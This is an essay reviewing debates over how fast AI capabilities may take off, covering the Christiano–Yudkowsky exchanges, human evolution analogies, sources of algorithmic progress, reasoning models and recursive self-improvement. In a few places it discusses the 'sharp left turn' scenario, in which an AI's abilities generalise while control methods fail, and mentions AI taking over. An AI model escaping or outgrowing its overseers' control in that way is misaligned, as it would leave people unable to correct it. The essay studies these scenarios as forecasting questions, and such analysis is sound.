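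The intervals were much shorter than Christiano expected, at around eight years. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, AI would go from the level of an average person to von Neumann's in about ten months. Christiano reported the result anyway, and admitted that he no longer thought the analogy was very good now that it seemed to undermine his point. The analogy is probably weak evidence for either side, since runners and racing cars have little to do with scientific talent. Even if it held, AI would be improving rapidly over those ten months rather than jumping.

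### Was it individuals or culture?

AI Impacts also questioned whether individual humans are so much cleverer than other apes. People may owe their success to language and other ways of sharing innovations, since a person who grew up without other people's knowledge would invent very little. On this view, the comparison with chimpanzees sets the accumulated work of billions of people against the efforts of a few apes, so it reveals little about what a somewhat better brain can do.

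But culture could have produced a sharp transition by itself. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), drawing on work by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass between individuals. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill reaches ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches twenty, and at 99% a hundred. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore make knowledge last much longer, which gives later generations more to build on.

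A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the number of teachable skills could rise gradually even if each one becomes teachable abruptly. Ngo agreed that the calculation was not conclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where one skill depends on another.

Intelligence and culture may also not be rival explanations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, argues that greater intelligence made humans more social, which in turn made them more intelligent. If so, there may be no answer to how much of the human lead over other apes came from each.

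AI has already largely made the transition to culture. Developers train language models on an enormous body of human writing and can copy everything a model has learned to any number of machines. An AI that approaches human ability will already have the benefits of shared knowledge, which early humans were discovering for the first time.

### Yudkowsky's reply: chimpanzees are not general

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano has misidentified what chimpanzees lack. He argues that they are nearly useless because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear power station requires chemistry, metallurgy, physics and many other skills our ancestors never practised, so natural selection could not have prepared any animal for each of them separately. It favoured people who could chip flint handaxes and outwit one another, and the brains that evolved to do this also turned out to be capable of nuclear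 engineering.

The next step in the argument is that natural selection had time to change only a modest number of genes, starting from an animal suited only to life as an ape. Yet humans gained an enormous range of new abilities more or less at once. So some small addition to an ape-like mind must make it generalise far more widely. In Yudkowsky's view, this is a fact about the possible designs for minds, and it remains true whatever evolution was selecting for.

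Yudkowsky accepts that people who aim for generality may reach it along a different path, so the curve should look "at least somewhat different". But he objects that Christiano goes from "different" to "smooth" without showing why. In Yudkowsky's view, a proper argument would describe how investment in brains turned into ability during human evolution, then work out how the same relationship would look with AI developers in charge. Christiano instead returns to a general expectation of smoothness, which Yudkowsky calls an argument from ignorance.

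This criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky's inference also has a gap. Human evolution shows that small changes to an ape's brain can bring very wide abilities, and that no intermediate design survives today, but not that such designs were impossible. If evolution wasn't selecting for breadth, we would expect to find no apes with intermediate abilities on either view.

The two returned to the subject later in 2021, when Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about an investor who wants faster cheetahs and can copy good ideas from any species. For millions of years, the investor would envy falcons and ignore humans, because human intelligence produced nothing faster than a cheetah until humans had a great deal of it. By then, they were about to take over the world. Commercial foresight would not have led the investor to humans sooner, and AI investors might overlook the most important line of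 research for the same reason.

Christiano replied that what matters for AI is when it can take over the work of designing better machines, rather than the race. He expected mediocre versions of that ability to be extremely valuable years before any takeover. The cheetah story has no equivalent, because no animal was helping natural selection to breed cheetahs. Christiano also disputed that intelligence becomes useful so late. He expected that an elephant with a human brain, given time to adapt, would beat ordinary elephants without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement. Christiano said he would want to hear from experts on animal movement.

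### Could developers overlook something just as simple?

In his essay, Ngo looks for weaknesses in both halves of Christiano's rebuttal. The rebuttal holds only if evolution missed some fairly simple improvements and AI developers will not miss similar ones. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%.

On evolution, Ngo asked why no other animal has anything close to human culture. Chimpanzees have good memories and complex social lives, and parrots can form words, but neither has even a primitive language. Ngo considered three explanations:

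- Culture may bring little benefit until a species is already close to human level in other ways (40% likely to be the main explanation).
- Culture might have been useful earlier, but selection on individuals didn't favour it, since a speaker needs a listener and a teacher may get nothing in return (45%).
- Culture may be too complex to evolve without advanced abilities already in place (15%).

Only the explanation from weak selection supports Christiano's argument. If culture suddenly becomes useful or achievable once other abilities reach a certain level, AI might show the same pattern even if developers try to make AI useful throughout its development. But Ngo saw a problem with the weak-selection explanation. Many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour, often beginning among relatives, so the difficulty of rewarding a teacher does not seem insurmountable.

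Ngo pointed out that whole fields, including AI, can neglect a good idea for years. Many AI researchers abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) set out the limits of simple ones. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

AI may be especially prone to such oversights because an optimisation process, rather than a person, sets a network's internal values, and researchers understand the result poorly. They may also have to train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow, much as human intelligence grew out of selection for something else. If new ideas work better with more computing power, an idea found late could have a larger effect than it would have had earlier.

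Shah thought this missed the point of the rebuttal. Christiano's claim was that developers and evolution select for different things, not that developers are clever and evolution is stupid. Developers who searched as blindly as evolution would still make fairly continuous progress in usefulness if they kept the most useful systems. To restore the analogy, Ngo would have to show that developers are not selecting for intelligence or for the ability to build on others' knowledge.

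Ngo replied that describing evolution as ignoring culture is roughly equivalent to describing it as pursuing fitness badly, because culture is eventually very good for fitness. Shah agreed that neither description was wrong but found the second useless for prediction. They also disagreed about a hypothetical breeding programme that selects monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected progress there to be much smoother than in human evolution, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

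Developers have missed simple improvements since then. In 2022, researchers showed that large language models solve many more mathematical problems when prompted to work step by step, with no change to the models themselves. But developers overlooked this for only a couple of years, and the models were useful in the meantime. Ngo was right to doubt that developers find every powerful change promptly, but for a leap as large as the human one, they would have to miss something much bigger for much longer, while a growing number of people looked for it.

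A commenter calculated that if Christiano's rebuttal needs both of his claims to be true, Ngo's figures gave it only a 15% chance of holding up (0.5 × 0.3). Ngo replied that it is hard to be confident, this many steps into an argument, that the debate is still about the right thing, and made only a small update towards a very fast takeoff.

### Is evolution a model of training at all?

Later writers questioned the comparison between human evolution and AI. By 2023, much of the discussion concerned the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much more widely while the methods that kept it under control stop working. Supporters often described evolution as a slow process that built a much faster one, the human brain, whose achievements then outpaced evolution's. They argued that training might likewise produce something inside an AI that learns much faster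 than training can teach it.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns far more during its life than evolution can write into its genes in one generation. When it dies, almost all of that learning disappears, and its descendants inherit only a slight change in the balance of genes. Human culture allowed people to keep what earlier generations had learned. Progress then accelerated enormously because learning could accumulate instead of starting again from nothing every generation.

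AI training does not throw away its results in this way, because the optimisation process adjusts a network directly on billions of examples, and developers carry data, code and methods from one model to the next. An AI therefore has no comparable store of lost learning to unlock. Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff from other causes, such as AI doing AI research. The essay won first prize in Open Philanthropy's competition for work on its views about AI.

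Some critics considered Pope's account of evolution misleading. Humans are not the only animals that pass on what they learn, since young chimpanzees learn from their elders how to find food and use tools. If culture accumulated gradually before humans, the contrast between other animals losing everything they learn and humans losing nothing is too sharp, and something else must explain why human culture began to grow so quickly. This objection weakens Pope's explanation of the human leap more than it weakens the observation that AI developers already preserve what their systems learn.

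The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Pope's broader conclusion that evolution should carry no weight in forecasts of AI. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argued that rejecting every historical comparison whose mechanism is understood and does not directly apply would mean discarding nearly all of them. Pope had used the example of an absurd car company, EVO-Inc, that fits landmines as hubcaps, and whose exploding cars give other manufacturers no reason to worry. He replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that two cases can look alike and still have entirely different causes, in which case the outcome of one is no guide to the other.

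Pope is right that if humans took off because of something AI lacks, their rise is not a reason to expect a similar leap from AI. But researchers still disagree about why humans took off. Until they agree, the human case deserves some weight, though less than it had before anyone proposed a cause that AI lacks.

### Tests on apes and brains

AI Impacts gave conditions for reconsidering these arguments, based on individual ability, shared innovation and brain size. Psychologists and neuroscientists have partial answers on all three, some from before 2018.

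In the best-known comparison of individual ability, published in 2007, a team led by the psychologist Esther Herrmann gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause and effect. They scored roughly twice as high as the apes on social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone else. Toddlers are a convenient comparison because they have absorbed relatively little culture, but their brains are also immature. Adults would do far better on the physical problems, and it is hard to know how much of that advantage comes from what others have taught them.

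Chimpanzees do better than humans on some measures. At Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat students at recalling the positions of numerals that flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second, although people later caught up with practice.

Young humans most clearly outperform apes at learning from others. Evolution could well have favoured this ability, so the finding partly meets AI Impacts' condition on individual ability. But learning from others also makes shared innovation possible, so the finding supports the cultural explanation too.

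Chimpanzees can learn from one another a skill that they fail to invent. In 2024, a team led by Edwin van Leeuwen described an experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. In three months, none of them discovered how to get food out of a puzzle box. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others picked up the method. But chimpanzees seem much worse at adding one improvement to another. Kevin Laland's group tested this in 2012 with a three-stage puzzle. Children often reached the last stage by teaching and copying one another, while chimpanzees almost never reached it.

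The timing of human success also favours culture as the explanation. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and had no modern science until the last few centuries. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human with a brain perhaps two-thirds the size of ours, survived for well over a million years without building a civilisation. Yudkowsky mentions *Homo erectus* as a slightly worse human that did not change the world, but our own species did not change it very much either for most of its history. A large enough brain may have been necessary, but human power grew most dramatically while the brain changed little.

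Brain-scan studies generally find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between a person's brain volume and intelligence test score. Squaring the correlation shows that brain volume is associated with only 4% to 9% of the variation in scores. Across species, the arrangement of a brain evidently matters as well as its size. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region heavily involved in controlling movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

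None of this is the evidence AI Impacts asked for. Individual humans are much better than apes at one important kind of learning, but shared knowledge explains much of what humans have done with that ability, and brain size only weakly predicts differences between people.

### Language models as a trial of the rebuttal

The rebuttal also implied that if apes are useless only because nobody selected them to be useful, developers should be able to build valuable AI systems with less than human generality. Yudkowsky had asked where to find the non-human primate that can drive a car with only ten times a person's accident rate. No such primate exists, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and their software is nowhere near AGI.

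Language models are a broader test. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns in training. A human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections. Parameters and connections are not equivalent, but by this crude count GPT-3 was hundreds of times smaller than even a chimpanzee's brain. Yet it could write passable prose on almost any subject. This is close to what AI Impacts said to expect from a small brain that someone had optimised for human-like success.

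In another 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered whether GPT-3 supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's, and that Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3. But Yudkowsky was not persuaded that developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

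His reason was that GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought it covered many subjects by memorising overlapping patterns from huge amounts of text, but lacked the deeper generality of a chimpanzee, let alone a person. On this account, useful language models arrived early because they could learn from so much human writing, and AI might still abruptly gain whatever separates humans from chimpanzees.

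The objection has some force, because language models learned from text that people had already written, a kind of help no ape had. Their early usefulness therefore reflects human culture as well as developers' choices. But this does little to support the original argument, because Christiano needed AI below human level to be valuable, and it is, whichever source the value comes from. In the same exchange with Yudkowsky, he predicted a succession of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would speed up programming considerably before anything more dramatic happened. Programmers were soon paying for such assistants, long before any of them could do a software engineer's whole job.

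Yudkowsky also argued that wide but shallow skills could make a later jump larger. When early humans became capable of general thought, they could not write code, do exact arithmetic or master Go in a day. An AI that acquired a deeper kind of generality would already have skills like these, and it would run on fast hardware that its developers could expand. So the usefulness of language models is evidence against the view that AI will matter little until AGI arrives, but an already useful system could still improve abruptly if it gained one crucial ingredient it had lacked.

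## Is there a single insight that would suddenly produce general intelligence?

If AI lacks one crucial ingredient, someone might find it in a single step. AI Impacts calls this argument "one algorithm". A simple technology takes only a few steps to discover, so if it is also very valuable, each step should bring enormous progress. If intelligence is simple, AI could stay weak until someone has the right idea, then become powerful soon afterwards.

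AI Impacts gave several reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. A large class of intellectual work might require little beyond the mental moves people use to play Go. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind modern AI, might already be the right algorithm. But in that case, progress would normally be gradual, because developers would mainly need to add hardware.

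The group was unconvinced, because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare. To be persuaded, it wanted a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Its later study of history offers little evidence of that tendency. Most of the ten large discontinuities it found were feats of engineering, such as a steamship, a bridge and an enormous gun. The 1987 superconductor comes closest to a simple invention, since it was a compound of four elements that other laboratories could soon make.

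In his essay, Christiano discusses a similar idea, a "secret sauce" that would make weak AI powerful. He asked people who believe in one for their best historical examples.

### Matrix multiplication as a test case

In 2019 a member of a reading group that had discussed the essay suggested matrix multiplication as an example. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. In that person's example, four key insights cut the time for one large problem from a decade to a year, then to a day, then to a second.

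The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be divided into quarters, and each quarter divided again, so the saving repeats at every level. A matrix with 1,024 rows allows ten levels, which reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of (8/7)¹⁰, or about 3.8. For very large matrices, the work grows as n²·⁸¹ instead of n³.

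Christiano replied that Strassen's method is slower than the textbook one for most matrices of reasonable size, including every matrix that computers could multiply in the 1970s. It uses fewer multiplications but many more additions, so it is faster only when the matrices are big. Even decades later, the gains were small and limited to unusually large problems.

Mathematicians lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. Then AI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI published the AI-generated method in October, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. On 24 November the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. The exponent had been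 falling by about 0.00012 a year since 1990, so the drop of 0.12 is a discontinuity equal to roughly a thousand years of progress at that rate.

But the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become very large. Suppose the textbook method takes n³ steps and the new one takes K × n^2.25, where K is a constant. The new method is faster only when n is greater than K^(4/3). If K is 100, it is faster for matrices with more than about 460 rows and would speed up a great deal of AI. If K is a million, it is faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, far larger than any in a neural network. The methods that held the record before 2026 have such large constants that nobody uses them.

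The proof therefore does not undermine Christiano's reply unless someone finds a version that works at practical sizes. But it is evidence against the more general assumption that slow progress in a well-studied field means little remains to be found. The exponent had barely moved for more than thirty years, yet it was still far from its limit.

Another commenter had suggested that AI might depend on some crucial sub-problem for which researchers were using an algorithm whose number of steps grew needlessly fast as the problem got larger. Christiano knew of no such case with a significant economic impact, and said that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is arguably such a case. James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965. It cut the number of steps from about n² to about n × log₂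 n, a hundredfold reduction for 1,024 data points, and much of digital signal processing came to rely on it.

The commenter also explained why such cases are rare. Once people have a nearly optimal method for a problem, no giant improvement remains, and they find good methods first for the problems they care about most.

### Universality and the "click"

The argument from universality rests on the premise that some ways of thinking eventually stop making progress, however long they continue, while others can keep finding and correcting their own mistakes, with a sharp threshold between the two.

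Christiano accepts that such a threshold may exist, and that crossing it might surprise everyone if AI were like a person with an impairment that slowly shrinks. But he argues that developers choose what to build. If universality is very useful, they will seek it as early as possible, even if that means accepting a slower or more expensive system. A universal system that needs a year to solve what a narrower one solves in an hour would be neither very useful nor very dangerous. On this view, the best available mix of universality, speed and cost improves gradually, even though universality itself is either present or absent.

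Christiano also thought that researchers in 2018 could already have built a universal AI, though an extremely slow one. The reading group doubted this and expected most AI researchers to doubt it too. If nobody knows how to make a system universal, developers cannot get universality by giving up speed. Christiano's answer therefore works only if universality requires no missing insight, which is what the secret sauce argument disputes.

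In a later exchange, a defender of the threshold argued that crossing it would make AI self-sustaining, because a system could then form new concepts and build on them without needing the outside world to correct its habits of thought. A critic replied that AI would already be part of many feedback loops by then, such as helping researchers build better AI, and saw no reason for one more to be much stronger. The defender answered that existing data may be enough to settle many open scientific questions. AI had predicted the shapes of proteins better than any hand-designed method, the defender argued, so the patterns must already have been in the data. But that AI was narrow, which suggests that developers can get some of these gains well before any system is universal.

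A related intuition is that understanding "clicks" when a learner who has struggled with scattered facts suddenly sees how they fit together. One commenter imagined copying their 12-year-old self many times and giving the copies the whole internet and a thousand years of subjective time. The commenter thought these copies would probably achieve little. Copies made at 19 might fail too, but they might produce something extremely valuable, because they could tell good information from bad and divide up the work sensibly. The commenter saw no obvious reason for the change between those ages to be gradual.

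A smooth change in ability could have this effect through compounding. If a group's knowledge grows by 1% a year, it multiplies about 21,000 times in a thousand years. If errors make it shrink by 1% a year, almost nothing is left. A tiny difference in ability separates the two outcomes. However, a group just above the threshold improves slowly at first. At 1% a year, its knowledge takes 70 years to double. That would give people plenty of warning if the AI thought at human speed, but at a thousand times that speed, the doubling would take less than a month.

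### Soares: new systems on steeper curves

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that the word "discontinuity" misdescribed his view. In a conversation reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), he said that different people build AI in different ways, and each system improves along its own curve. The main question, in his view, was not whether an AI leaps in intelligence as it learns. He expected some of the curves to be extremely steep early on, as Google's was when its search engine went from not working at all to working a little. He thought a new system might sometimes overtake all of human knowledge in an afternoon.

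Soares used AlphaZero as an example. Its learning curve had no massive jumps, but DeepMind had redesigned an earlier Go program rather than just training it more, and the new version learned much faster. Soares thought the disagreement was about whether most improvement in early AGI would come from existing systems progressing along their learning curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones.

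Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one. A leap during training matters only if the finished system is far ahead of its predecessors, and in that case the discussion should be about the gap between the systems. So Soares's scenario is also a discontinuity in her sense if the new system ends up far better than the old one.

Go shows that a system's rapid improvement during training surprises the world only when no existing system is comparable to the finished one. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours of training. To anyone watching only that system, superhuman play would have seemed sudden, but an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's top players the year before.

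### Where AI's gains in efficiency came from

The transformer is the most obvious candidate for a great insight in recent AI. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and nearly all large language models use it. Before then, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once.

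Better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an influential estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and measured how much computing power each needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient.

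The move from LSTMs to transformers stood out because its benefit grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating these results along the trend in training budgets for notable models, which were well below the very largest, gave an advantage of about 77-fold for 2017, and 352-fold for an early style of transformer in 2023. A better way of dividing computing power between larger models and more training data added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could explain.

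The figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Even so, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, largely endorsed the explanation.

If the figures are even roughly right, a couple of insights produced most of the algorithmic progress, as believers in a secret sauce would expect. But the benefits arrived over many years. Suppose an invention makes training ten times more efficient at first, and this advantage doubles each time developers use ten times as much computing power. After six such increases, the invention makes training 640 times more efficient. An outsider would see steady algorithmic progress, even though all of it came from applying one discovery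 with more computing power.

The first step may still have been a sizeable jump. A 77-fold gain is a little over six doublings, or about four years of progress if efficiency doubles every eight months. If efficiency had previously taken more than about 19 months to double, the gain would equal more than ten years of progress. That is possible, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most other improvements contributed little. However, they compared a plain LSTM with a transformer that includes later refinements, and researchers had been combining LSTMs with attention, the transformer's central mechanism, since 2014. In the paper that introduced it, the transformer beat the best earlier systems on a translation task by only a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

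ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the next great insight could produce results sooner, because developers spent most of those years scaling up and now have the computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that an idea offering a threefold gain today might offer a hundredfold gain if discovered later, when training runs are larger. The gain would then come abruptly instead of building gradually.

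Growing scale also makes such an idea harder to miss. In Forethought's example of a world that never discovered the transformer, even a terrible version might by 2026 be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so someone would surely notice it. Researchers could still miss a method that does worse than its rivals in small experiments and better only in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist, and researchers would have to commit a lot of computing power before they could recognise one.

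Better training data also explains part of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. The comparison begins after the transformer was introduced and uses far less computing power than leading developers do, so it may understate the value of better designs at large scale. But the data improved through a series of engineering steps to collect more of the web and filter it better, rather than through a single discovery.

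### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent "reasoning" model. Developers train these models by having them write out long chains of reasoning and rewarding those that end in a correct answer, usually in subjects such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. Forethought says this was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

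Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of reasoning models is about equal to that of ten times more computing power in training, although these models also use much more when they answer. The computing power used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain equals a little over a year and a half of growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This resembles Soares's picture of a new kind of system that improves faster, but the jump in ability was modest. Step-by-step prompting was also a weaker predecessor of the method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model within about four months.

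This kind of training may have its own threshold, because developers can reward a model for success only if it sometimes succeeds. A model that makes 1,000 attempts at a problem will produce about ten correct answers to learn from if each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, but almost certainly none if the chance is one in a million. Small models seem to gain much less from the method than large ones, though Forethought considers the evidence inconclusive. So an old idea can start to work fairly suddenly once the underlying models are good enough.

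### Byrnes's "brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes makes the fullest recent case for a missing insight in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make AI safe, believes that language models will never become AGI. He expects someone to discover a very different, brain-like kind of AI that goes from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. This jump would not require AI to improve itself, although self-improvement could make it even faster.

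Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, simple enough for a small genome to specify. People have learned to farm, program computers and build rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists, which researchers have spent decades looking for without success. He thinks language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

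Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are extreme. But he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a $1 million prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated it, so a large reward does not guarantee a quick answer. The comparison fits AI products less well, because companies already sell AI that almost does a job, while a proof that almost works is worth little.

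Byrnes's most unusual claim is that only zero to 30 person-years of research would remain once the new approach does anything impressive. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, puts the figure in the millions. Byrnes also guesses that training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the computing power used for leading language models in 2022, or roughly one gaming computer's graphics chip.

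The estimate is small because brain-like AI would not get its abilities by imitating people. Language models became useful early because they copy what humans have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, and would attract little attention until it could do something that language models cannot. Byrnes thinks that by then it would have overcome every obstacle he can imagine on the way to superintelligence. Gradualists say that developers will already have used any easy source of improvement, such as greater speed or more artificial neurons. Byrnes answers that something else must then be holding the system back, and he cannot see what it would be.

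Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in the comments that the answer is efficiency. The first version of a new approach might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap would take time. He expected that someone would use a huge cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also argued that an approach with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers needed years of research to build one.

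Greenblatt expected developers to combine the new approach with imitation, which would make it useful sooner. Byrnes thought imitation would get in the way. He argued that if Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would only hinder her learning. Greenblatt replied that people learn a great deal from others' examples, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data.

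Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and his predicted new approach to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs already played quite well. By that analogy, language models would automate much of human work before the new approach overtook them, and superintelligence would not arrive in a world much like today's. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming tools. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, which is already well beyond that.

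A different commenter argued that because natural selection keeps only changes that help at the time, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts. If there are twenty, researchers might build something impressive with the first few and need years to find the others. Byrnes replied that partial versions may do nothing that language models cannot already do, in which case nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly complete. Another participant suggested that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece, even though its inventors had a working engine at every stage.

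In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes returned to the question of how long refinement takes. Relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer amount to only about a factor of ten. To him this suggests that researchers soon get close to the best an approach can do with the data and hardware they have, so a new approach would not need long refinement. He tested the estimate on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He attributed that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of about 6), better data (about 8), better learning algorithms (about 5) and more efficient use of the chips (about 2.5).

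Commenters thought this understated the later improvements. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Another argued that training for reasoning, which Byrnes had put in a separate category, should count as algorithmic progress because it lets a much smaller model match a larger one. Byrnes considers the history of language models fairly weak evidence about a different kind of AI.

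Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also expects new ideas to matter. He said that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). But even if new ideas are needed, one may not be enough. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* noted that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one, and saw no sign that AI is a single simple insight away from such an algorithm.

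In 2025 Byrnes put the new approach "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and he expects it to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before superintelligence, so the lack of any sign of it in 2026 is only slight evidence against him. The evidence would be much stronger if a brain-like system did something language models could not, but then took years of further research to match people at everything else.

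## Would AI that improves AI produce a sudden break?

Byrnes's scenario depends on somebody discovering a new kind of AI, but Good's intelligence explosion requires only AI that can design a better AI, round after round. If each round makes the next one quicker, progress speeds up without further help from people.

Good left open how long each round would take and how much it would add. Yudkowsky took up both questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly through an argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Kurzweil expected the doublings to keep their usual pace even after machines became superintelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still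 need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

If thinking were the only input, they would need 47 seconds. Chips also require factories and materials, so the real time would be much longer. But the example shows that the historical pace of Moore's law depended on who was doing the research, so it need not stay the same once something other than humans does that work.

### Mediocre before great

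AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate everything else. For example, computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without the process running away. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* adds that every recursive process in the Earth's history has reached some limit, or the planet would not exist in its current form.

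A limit may be a long way off, though. The chain reaction in an atomic bomb stops when the explosion blows the fuel apart, but by then it has released enough energy to destroy a city. The history of feedback loops is a good reason to expect AI progress to level off eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it to level off early.

Christiano accepts that AI research done by AI will lead to runaway growth, but disagrees that it would begin suddenly. He argues that some AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before any AI is great at it, and that AI will speed up research slightly, then significantly, then radically. He regards this as another step in an acceleration that is already under way. He has in mind the pattern the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993, that the human population had grown faster as it became larger over the last million years.

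Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like this. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. He pointed out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost equal but give hugely different results. A slightly better self-improver might therefore behave quite differently from a slightly worse one.

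The arithmetic partly supports him. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and each neutron introduced from outside leads to only about 1,000 in total. If the average is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. But the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double, which is seven thousandths of a second if a generation lasts ten microseconds and 58 years if it lasts a month.

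| Multiplication factor | Generations to double | At 10 microseconds each | At one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 693 | 7 milliseconds | 58 years |
| 1.01 | 70 | 0.7 milliseconds | 6 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 0.07 milliseconds | 7 months |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 milliseconds | 1 month |

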